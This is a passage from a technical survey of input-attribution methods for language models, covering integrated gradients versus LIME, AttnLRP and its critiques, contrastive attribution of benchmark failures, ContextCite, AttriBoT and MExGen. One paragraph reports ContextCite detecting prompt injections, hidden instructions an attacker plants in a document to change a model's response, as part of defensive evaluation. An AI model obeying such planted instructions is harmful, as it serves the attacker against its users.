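Memory could account for some of this. In a forward pass, the GPU can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, which leaves room to process many masked prompts in one batch. A backward pass needs those results again, so the GPU has to keep them. Storing them takes roughly 5 megabytes per token for the larger model, so 25 copies of a 300-token text would need nearly 40 gigabytes, plus 16 for the model itself. That still fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. Longer explanations might have required smaller batches, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse a sevenfold advantage. Memory is a bigger problem on smaller GPUs, and Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* compresses the model's weights to 4 bits to save memory.

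The ranking of the two methods probably reflects the software more than the mathematics. Admoni and colleagues used Captum for both methods. The gradient class in Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* computes scores for each generated token as well as for the whole text, whereas LIME returns scores only for the whole text. If the gradient class repeats the 25 steps for every token, an explanation of 100 tokens takes 2,500 steps, equivalent to 7,500 forward passes, or 15 times as much computation as LIME. Scoring the whole text needs only 25 steps, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Even if Admoni and colleagues didn't use this class, integrated gradients still had to run without Unsloth's optimisations.

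### Ranks against magnitudes

Admoni and colleagues compared the scores for an answer and its explanation in two ways. One was cosine similarity, as in CC-SHAP. The other was Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation, and there are $m$ tokens, then

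$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose four tokens score 10, 1, 2 and 3 for the answer and 10, 3, 2 and 1 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.96, because the first token dominates both lists. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2, because the other three tokens are ranked in reverse order.

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly. For the larger model on ECQA, with LIME, the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best, while the corresponding cosines were 0.077 and 0.087. They also report that Spearman correlations were consistently higher than cosines, but their table has exceptions, including both ARC datasets, where the larger model with LIME had a higher mean cosine.

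A wide spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between explanations. If five explanations ranked a prompt's roughly 80 scored tokens completely at random, the highest and lowest of their Spearman correlations would be about 0.26 apart on average, almost exactly the gap on ECQA. Most tokens in a prompt matter little, and their order can change with the random masks, but Spearman weights a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. The spread may therefore contain a lot of noise.

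The choice of attribution method affected the results even more than the choice of similarity measure. These are the mean Spearman correlations over the five explanations:

| Dataset | 8B, LIME | 3B, LIME | 8B, integrated gradients | 3B, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
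| CODAH | 0.20 | 0.19 | – | 0.45 |

With integrated gradients, the models look two to four times as self-consistent as they do with LIME. The ranking of the models also changes on ECQA and both ARC datasets, where the smaller model scores higher with LIME and the larger one with integrated gradients, though on ARC-Easy the second difference is less than 0.01. Measured by cosine, integrated gradients show almost no similarity, with means of about 0.02 throughout. This may be because a few very large scores dominate the cosine and don't match between answer and explanation, while the order of the remaining tokens is fairly stable.

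The bank's size is most useful for a negative result. With LIME, explanations of correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same scores. The differences in mean Spearman correlation ranged from −0.011 to 0.005, with no consistent direction. A study of 100 questions could not have ruled out differences several times as large. The result is also plausible, since a model can accurately describe the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer.

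### Training models to match their answers

Admoni and colleagues then used the scores to train the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. For each question, they paired the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman correlations.

In an early version of the paper, which used LIME, training raised the larger model's mean correlation on new ECQA questions from 0.18 to 0.20, and on ARC-Easy from 0.12 to 0.15. The smaller model gained less than 0.01 on either dataset. The improvements carried over to other datasets. For example, after training on ECQA, the larger model rose from 0.19 to 0.22 on CODAH. These gains are well outside the margins of error, but picking the highest-scoring of five explanations from the untrained model gives a much larger gain, reaching 0.31 on ECQA. Some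 of that advantage is luck, and the selection requires six attributions for each question.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only the preferred explanations, did not produce comparable gains. This is probably because the model wrote those explanations itself, so imitating them teaches it little. The difference between a preferred and a rejected explanation provides more information about what leads to a high score.

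The side effects of training were minor. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point, and three graduate students rated 80 explanations as about equally plausible before and after. The results for Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another family, are less convincing. The average correlation for its worst explanations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Changes this small could just as well mean that the training had no effect, though Admoni and colleagues see the same pattern as in the Llama models. They tested Qwen only on ECQA because of the computation needed to build a full bank for another model.

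Training also changes the model, so when the trained model explains an answer that the untrained model gave, the result at best approximates self-consistency, as Admoni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two methods, different best explanations

Admoni and colleagues trained models with integrated gradients, but the models did not improve when scored with LIME. Across eight comparisons, the mean Spearman correlation changed by between −0.005 and 0.004, always within the margins of error. Training with LIME did not reliably raise integrated-gradients scores either. A model that had learned to base its explanations on the same inputs as its answers should have improved on both measures.

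The two methods already disagree in the training data. According to Admoni and colleagues, LIME and integrated gradients rank the same explanation highest only about 20 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected from picking at random among five candidates. This figure is informative only if both methods scored the same five texts, since separately sampled sets would match by chance anyway. So for any given question, the explanation one method ranks highest doesn't help predict which one the other will rank highest.

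Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture fundamentally different notions of what makes an input relevant. This is possible, because two methods can disagree even when neither makes an error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it is smaller at every point along the path from the baseline. Shapley values and LIME with equal weights split the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

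Noise in LIME's choices would also produce 20 per cent agreement. If LIME's choice among five similar explanations depended mainly on which 500 masks it drew, no other method could agree with it more often than chance, however faithful that method was. The training results are evidence against LIME's choices being purely random, because a model can't learn from pure noise in a way that carries over to new datasets. But the model could have learned something superficial, such as repeating the question's wording, and LIME's preference could still be mostly random in individual cases.

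A larger bank narrows the margin of error around each average, but it doesn't shrink the gap between 0.18 and 0.42. Someone measuring a model's self-consistency would see this disagreement by scoring a hundred questions with both methods, but would miss it by scoring ten thousand with LIME alone. A large sample is more useful for comparisons within one method, such as between correct and incorrect answers, though even those conclusions apply only to relevance as that method measures it.

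Running LIME a second time with new random masks could distinguish between the two possible reasons for the disagreement. If the second run usually gives the same best explanation as the first, the two methods really measure different things. If it rarely does, 500 masks are too few, and the comparison with integrated gradients reveals little about either method. For 200 questions and one model, the second run would take 600,000 forward passes, less than half a per cent of the number that LIME required for the whole bank.

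## Relevance propagation in one backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every token of a prompt with one forward pass and one backward pass. It draws no random masks, so repeated runs give the same scores. Its inventors used it in 2015 to find which pixels led an image classifier to its prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, but only to compare attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues worked out rules for the whole transformer, so that relevance can be traced from the output back to the prompt.

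### Dividing up the logit

LRP treats the output token's logit as the total relevance. It then works backward one layer at a time, dividing the relevance of each number among the numbers that produced it. In a linear layer, where input $x_i$ contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to output $z_j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

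Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 from "friends" and 1 from "hamburger", and two outputs that already have relevances of 2 and 5.

| | From "friends" | From "hamburger" | Output | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 × 2 = 6 | −2 × 1 = −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second output | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 | 5 |

"Friends" supplied 6/4 of the first output and 2/5 of the second, so it receives 3 + 2 = 5. "Hamburger" receives −1 + 3 = 2. The two add up to 7, the same total as before, a property called conservation. If the layer also adds a constant, or bias, to an output, the constant takes a share of the relevance, so less reaches the prompt.

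### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Attention layers multiply value vectors, which carry information from each token, by attention weights, which set how much of each vector to use. Both factors depend on the prompt, so the linear rule doesn't fit. Applying it to each factor in turn would distribute the relevance twice, so AttnLRP gives half to each. The equal split is also the Shapley value of a product, because setting either factor to zero makes the result zero.

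The half that goes to the attention weights must then pass through softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores at all. Achtibat and colleagues treat that part as a hidden bias. If $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

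$$R_i = x_i\Bigl(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Bigr)$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If those weights have relevances of 3 and 0, the scores receive relevances of 1.61 and −0.81. The second is negative because a higher score for that token would reduce the first token's weight. The scores' relevances total only 0.81 of the original 3, and the hidden bias absorbs the rest.

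Other researchers had used rules that force softmax to conserve relevance. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMA 2, the relevance scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and looked like random noise. Those rules can assign relevance to a softmax input of zero, and the next step of the backward pass then divides by that zero.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem because they rescale each vector to a standard size. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the output unchanged, so a gradient-based rule would assign the vector almost no relevance. AttnLRP treats the divisor in this rescaling as a constant and passes the relevance straight through. CP-LRP, a variant from 2022, already did this, but it also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes through the value vectors and none through softmax.

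### A modified gradient × input

Software doesn't have to carry out these rules one by one. Divide the relevance of each number by the number itself and call the result $g_i = R_i/x_i$. Without $\varepsilon$, the linear rule becomes

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j$$

This is how an ordinary backward pass computes gradients. The other rules need only small local changes:

| Part of the model | An ordinary backward pass multiplies by | AttnLRP multiplies by |
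|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | the weights | the weights |
| Activation function | its slope | its output divided by its input |
| Product of two factors | the other factor | half the other factor |
| Softmax | its derivatives | its derivatives |
| Normalisation | its derivatives | one over the divisor, held constant |

In the backward pass, AttnLRP replaces the slope of an activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For example, at an input of 1, the activation function GELU has a slope of 1.08 and an output of 0.84, so AttnLRP uses 0.84. It then multiplies each number in a token's embedding by that number's modified gradient and adds up the results to get the token's score.

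In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that the two procedures are equivalent and use this to write simpler, faster code. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same shortcut to forecasting models.

The changes don't fix saturation. In the one-input network from the discussion of integrated gradients, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU outputs zero at $x = 2$. The constant 1 therefore receives all the relevance and $x$ gets none, as with ordinary gradient × input.

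### What one pass costs

For a 60-token question, AttnLRP takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, compared with 61 for leave-one-out, 121 for SHAP and 500 for LIME. Longer explanations don't require more passes, because the backward pass can start from all the output tokens at once. Scoring the whole Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank with AttnLRP would take a little over two GPU hours, compared with 390 for LIME under the same assumptions.

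The saving grows with the length of the input. For a prompt of 12,000 tokens and a model with 4 billion parameters, leave-one-out on single tokens would take one GPU more than an hour and a half. AttnLRP would take about a second and a half, if the results fit in memory.

Memory is a constraint at that length, because the intermediate results of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 60 gigabytes, at about 5 megabytes per token. Checkpointing stores only some of these results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, but the model must run a second forward pass. An ablation method needs no more memory than ordinary use of the model.

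The backward pass also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out models that companies offer only through an API. Leave-one-out needs only the output probabilities. Because the propagation rules depend on the type of layer, the code must also be adapted to each architecture. The AttnLRP library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), includes examples for LLaMA and other models, and a slower version that shows the mathematics explicitly. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to avoid this work by using the record of operations that automatic differentiation software already keeps. It still needs a rule for each type of operation, but many architectures share the same operations.

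### The original evidence

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with a two-sided deletion test. They replaced tokens in order, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. These are the results for LLaMA 2 7B on 4,000 examples from each dataset:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) |
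|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

In a second test, which used questions about a text passage, the token AttnLRP scored highest lay inside the correct answer 96 per cent of the time for Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. The gap was only three percentage points for Flan-T5-XL. This test comes closer to measuring plausibility, since it assumes the model relied on the words a person would point to.

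The comparison leaves out the methods that AttnLRP is supposed to replace. Achtibat and colleagues ran SHAP only on image models, because it needed too much computation on large language models, and they didn't include leave-one-out. The one ablation method in the language tests, AtMan, suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and did worse than AttnLRP on both datasets in the table. So the results are good evidence that AttnLRP beats other methods that need little computation on a deletion test, but they don't show how much accuracy it loses compared with careful ablation.

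In 2025, Arras and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the most similar decomposition methods, the older form of LRP and ALTI-Logit, which stops tracing relevance when it reaches a feed-forward layer. They tested the methods on subject-verb agreement. In a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the verb should be "are" because of "keys". They attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, then measured how much of the relevance fell on the subject. All the methods need a similar number of passes, so there is little reason to prefer one for its use of compute.

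Arras and colleagues also explain that plain gradients are exact but describe only how the model's output responds to tiny changes, whereas decomposition accounts for the output itself but treats nonlinear parts of the model as linear. Whether that approximation is acceptable depends on how well the scores predict the effect of real changes to the prompt. A grammar test can't establish this, because a model may pick the right verb from a cue the test doesn't expect, and the test would then mark a faithful attribution wrong. Two of the researchers, Lapuschkin and Samek, also helped develop AttnLRP, which makes tests by other groups more valuable.

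### Where relevance departs from leave-one-out

One such test is by You and colleagues, who compare AttnLRP with leave-one-out. They first show that AttnLRP, unlike leave-one-out, lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that multiplies 2 by 3 first assigns a relevance of 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result, then splits the latter into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. A network that multiplies 3 by 4 first assigns 12 to the 2 instead of 6.

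| Input | Multiplying 2 × 3 first | Multiplying 3 × 4 first | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 8 |

Each equal split is a Shapley value for its own multiplication, but the chain of splits isn't a Shapley value for the whole product.

You et al. then built two small image classifiers that have identical weights and always give the same output, differing only in the order of their matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were near zero (0.07 and −0.07). These networks have no softmax, which in an ordinary transformer sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the problem may be less severe in practice than in this example.

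Their second experiment used BERT, which is much older and smaller than today's models, on short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap below is a two-sided measure like the one Achtibat and colleagues used.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
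| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Bypassing softmax, as CP-LRP does, more than doubles the agreement on short sentences but hardly changes it on full reviews. The improvement comes mostly from the middle and later layers. You et al. offer two explanations. First, when attention is spread evenly, the softmax weights depend little on the input, yet relevance still flows through them. Second, a rule based on small changes can't predict what happens when a token is removed entirely.

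They conclude that softmax is a major source of error in LRP. The deletion gaps make that less certain, because on full reviews both forms of LRP do about twice as well as leave-one-out, which is treated as the standard. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores, so a method whose scores differ from it may be more accurate. AttnLRP's correlation of 0.25 with leave-one-out shows that it is a poor substitute for that method, but not that its scores are unfaithful.

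It is also unclear whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is the better variant. On IMDB, AttnLRP did better on deletion with LLaMA 2, but CP-LRP did better with BERT.

Integrated gradients had no correlation with leave-one-out on either dataset. That fits their disagreement with LIME, another ablation method, in the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

### Why this token and not that one

A token's logit is awkward to explain because it can rise without the token becoming more probable, if the other logits rise too. Contrastive attribution instead explains the difference between two tokens' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in the difference.

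In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP in this way to study mistakes on four standard benchmarks. One prompt asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. A positive score means that a word pushed the model towards the comma, and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards " and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative score, but it had one only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B.

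Tan and colleagues could analyse a failure only if they found the first wrong token and a replacement for it that corrected the rest of the answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

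About four-fifths of the failures dropped out. On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that no single replacement token corrected the answer, which accounted for two-thirds of all failures. More computing power wouldn't have made these cases usable, because they can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens.

Among the usable cases, the token scores alone revealed the problem in most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but they did so less often on MATH. An appendix gives exact figures for 57 failures outside GAIA2, and in 23 of them the scores didn't help identify the problem. The percentages in the table imply about 145 usable failures on IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In one MATH case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and, after "1.4", wrote a 0 instead of a 1. This was a calculation error, so there was no neglected word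 for input attribution to find.

"Informative" here means that people looking at the coloured text thought they could see the cause. Two annotators initially agreed on 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88 per cent of EvalPlus cases after discussing their criteria. In a separate, more objective check on 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. They did not compare these results with masking random tokens, so some of the changes may have come simply from damaging the prompt.

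They also report that the scores shift towards the correct token in larger and better-trained models, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. Much of this shift follows from the method, because the scores approximately add up to the difference between the logits. When a better model gives the correct token a higher logit, the total has to move towards that token too. It is more informative to look at how the change divides between the instruction and the rest of the text.

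### Many targets in one batch

When the token scores were uninformative, Tan and colleagues traced how relevance moved between layers. This takes a separate backward pass for every token position in a layer, so a 1,508-token input needs up to 1,508 passes for one pair of layers. They put $B$ copies of the input into one batch and gave each copy a different target, which divides the number of passes by $B$.

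Batching leaves the total number of operations about the same but saves time by using the GPU more fully. It helps most on short inputs, which already took little time. With the smallest model and 63 tokens, a batch of 16 cut the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. With 1,508 tokens, a batch of 8 cut it from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, but a batch of 16 took 3.5 seconds and used twice as much memory.

### Scores that pass through generated tokens

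A single backward pass can't trace all of an answer's relevance back to the question when the model reasons at length first. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers the hamburger question. Each token becomes input for the next, so the backward pass from the answer ends at the reasoning tokens as well as at the question. If 8 of 10 units of relevance fall on the reasoning, the question's tokens share only the remaining 2. The word "friends" might then score almost nothing even though it shaped the whole argument.

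The gradient can't continue from a reasoning token to the words that led to it, because choosing a token is a discrete step. A researcher can instead attribute each reasoning token separately, starting with the last one, and pass its relevance on to earlier tokens. That takes up to 5,000 further backward passes, roughly as much computation as 10,000 forward passes, and any error in one step carries over into the next. Batching can shorten the running time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

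Ablation has the same problem. Removing "friends" while keeping the written reasoning measures only the word's direct effect on the answer. Including its indirect effect requires having the model write new reasoning after the word is removed. This is slow, and it has to be repeated many times if the model samples its words at random.

Tan and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by switching off the models' thinking mode on every benchmark except GAIA2. To check this choice, they switched thinking on for 21 IFEval failures. The annotations stayed the same in 16 cases. In four others, the reasoning changed which tokens could be compared, and in the last, the model never stopped generating text. They suggest attributing whole phrases or reasoning steps in future, which would reduce the number of targets from thousands of tokens to perhaps dozens of steps. This approach would also suit mistakes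 that build up gradually, where no single token is the first wrong one.

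## Fewer and cheaper ablations with ContextCite and AttriBoT

AttnLRP is fast, but its scores often don't match the effect of removing part of the prompt. ContextCite and AttriBoT, both from 2024, still remove text and rerun the model, but they save computation by removing larger pieces, running fewer passes or doing less work in each pass. Both deal with models that answer a question or write a summary from a document in the prompt.

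Suppose the document is an 800-token article about a bridge, with 8 paragraphs of five 20-token sentences each, and the question is when the bridge opened. Leave-one-out on single tokens takes 801 forward passes, including one for the full article. Leave-one-out on the 40 sentences takes 41. Scoring sentences instead of tokens therefore removes about 95 per cent of the passes, before any other savings from ContextCite or AttriBoT.

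### Random ablations and a sparse fit

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) looked for the sentences that lead a model to make a statement, which aren't always the sentences that support it. If a model misreads "construction began in 1924" and answers that the bridge opened in 1924, the sentence about construction caused the answer but doesn't support it.

Like LIME, ContextCite fits a linear model to the results of random ablations and uses the model's coefficients as scores. But it deletes whole sentences, each with a probability of one half, and weights all ablations equally. It also converts the probability $p$ of the original statement to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logit-scaled probability, before fitting the model.

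The conversion helps because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward for a linear model. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.01 without either of two sentences, and each sentence multiplies its odds by ten. The probability is then 0.09 with one sentence and 0.50 with both. Adding a sentence raises the probability by 0.08 if the other is missing and by 0.41 if it is present, but raises the logit by 2.3 in both cases.

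The fitting method is the Lasso. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when ablation $i$ keeps sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the logit-scaled probability, the Lasso chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij}\Bigr]^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes the size of the weights, so a sentence keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

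### Why 32 ablations can be enough

Without the penalty, 32 ablations couldn't determine 40 weights, because infinitely many combinations would fit the results perfectly. The penalty solves this problem if only a few sentences matter. Suppose a single sentence gives the opening date. Each ablation keeps about half of the sentences, and the answer's probability shows whether that sentence was kept. Each result rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so 40 fall to 20, then 10, then 5, and about six ablations find the sentence. An article of 1,000 sentences would need only about ten.

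ContextCite needs more ablations when the model relies on several sentences or its output is noisy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a known result from statistics to argue that the number needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of relevant sentences and $d$ the total. This explains why the number can be small, but only experiments can show that 32 is enough.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B summarised news articles and answered questions about Wikipedia articles, with 1,000 examples of each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed each sentence in turn and counted it as relevant if the probability of a statement changed by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even though the Wikipedia articles had 103 sentences on average. The Lasso needed fewer ablations for fitting than ordinary regression did to predict the results of new ablations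 accurately. In an example with 98 sentences, 32 ablations were enough to identify the two sentences behind the answer.

The count of relevant sentences is probably too low, because leave-one-out misses facts that an article repeats.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured the drop in log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scored sentences, and the linear datamodeling score. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes only one sentence, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. ContextCite's advantage over it must therefore come from tests that remove several sentences.

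Another check used prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's response. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers had planted the instructions themselves, so they knew which text ContextCite should identify. However, two of the attack datasets had only about 20 examples each.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. This overstates the computation for a long document, because each ablation removes about half of the text. For the bridge article, the model reads about 12,800 tokens across 32 ablations, as many as in 16 passes over the full article. The same set of ablations can also be used to attribute every statement in a response.

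### Three ways to make leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT keeps leave-one-out scores as its target and approximates them with less computation. Liu and colleagues combine three main techniques.

Caching avoids processing the same text twice. In each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use. They depend only on the text up to that token, so removing sentence 30 of the bridge article leaves the keys and values of the first 29 sentences unchanged. The computer can store them during the pass over the full article and start each later pass where the text changes. In theory, this saves half of the operations, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The scores changed only by small rounding errors. Caching would hardly help ContextCite, because its random deletions usually change the article within the first sentence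 or two.

Hierarchical attribution scores paragraphs first. The researcher removes each of the article's 8 paragraphs in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores and deletes the other six. Leave-one-out on the ten remaining sentences then runs on an article of only 200 tokens. Including one pass over the full article and one over the shortened version, the total is 20 passes. For $N$ sentences of $T$ tokens in groups of $H$, with a fraction $\beta$ of the groups kept, the ablations take

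$$2PTN\Bigl[\bigl(\beta^2 + \tfrac{1}{H}\bigr)N - \beta - 1\Bigr]$$

operations. If the number of paragraphs kept stays constant as the document grows, the saving approaches a factor of $H$, or five for the bridge article.

In proxy modelling, the large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family measures how probable that answer is after each ablation. Using an 8-billion-parameter proxy for a 70-billion-parameter model cuts the computation by a factor of almost nine. A more careful version uses the small model only to select promising sentences, then rescores them with the large model.

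The estimates below are for the bridge article and a model with 70 billion parameters running at 200 trillion operations per second. They leave out the question and the answer, as Liu and colleagues' formulas do.

| Method | Passes | Tokens read | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, tokens | 801 | 640,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| Leave-one-out, sentences | 41 | 32,000 | 22 seconds |
| Leave-one-out, sentences, with caching | 41 | 16,400 | 11 seconds |
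| ContextCite | 32 | 12,800 | 9 seconds |
| Hierarchical | 20 | 8,400 | 6 seconds |
| Hierarchical, with caching | 20 | 4,700 | 3 seconds |
| Hierarchical, with caching and an 8B proxy | 20 | 4,700 | 0.4 seconds |
| Hierarchical, with caching and a 1B proxy | 20 | 4,700 | 0.05 seconds |

The last method is about 480 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out on sentences. The smaller model accounts for a factor of 70, and reading less text accounts for a factor of about 7.

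How the methods rank depends on the length of the document. In an article ten times as long, with 80 paragraphs, the hierarchical method would need 92 passes. ContextCite would need about 52 if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same, because its number of ablations grows logarithmically with the number of sentences. It would also process about a third as many tokens as the hierarchical method without caching.

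### How closely AttriBoT matches exact scores

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They checked their assumptions with Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score for removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The large model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 with those from the 1-billion-parameter proxy.

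A few very large scores can dominate a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also used a statistical test to find the sentences with unusually high exact scores, and checked how highly each approximation ranked them. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter proxy scored highest included 85 per cent of the ones that stood out for the large model. This makes the proxy a useful filter, but the 15 per cent it misses cannot be recovered later.

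AttriBoT's fastest settings were more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and approximated its results more closely than earlier methods did. Liu and colleagues say that AttriBoT can attribute an answer 30 times faster than the large model writes it. Writing an answer took an average of 18 GPU-seconds on HotpotQA, so attributing one would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds. If both speed-ups apply to HotpotQA, attributing answers to 1,000 questions would take about ten GPU-minutes, compared with 50 GPU-hours for exact leave-one-out.

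AttriBoT could make these comparisons only where it was practical to compute exact leave-one-out. It cut each SQuAD 2.0 article to its first ten paragraphs and left out scientific papers in QASPER that had 60 or more paragraphs. The results therefore don't cover the very long documents for which reducing compute matters most.

Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measure accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, which AttriBoT was built to approximate. ContextCite estimates a sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing. If the article repeats the opening date, ContextCite should give both mentions a positive score, while leave-one-out gives both zero. This difference would count as an error by ContextCite.

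### From sentences to words with MExGen

Sentence scores don't show which words mattered. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It scores all the sentences, divides only the highest-scoring ones above a threshold into phrases or words, and then scores everything again. Unlike AttriBoT, it keeps the rest of the document in the prompt.

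In the bridge article, MExGen could split two of the 40 sentences into 15 words each, so it would score 40 units in the first round and 68 in the second. With leave-one-out, that takes 109 passes, compared with 801 for scoring every token. MExGen can also use C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time. At the recommended 5 or 10 ablations per unit, C-LIME would need 540 or 1,080 passes, so at 10 it would need more passes than scoring every token by leave-one-out.

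The extra passes brought little benefit in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the change in output. These are some of the results, with higher values being better:

| Task | Model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM) | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
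| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
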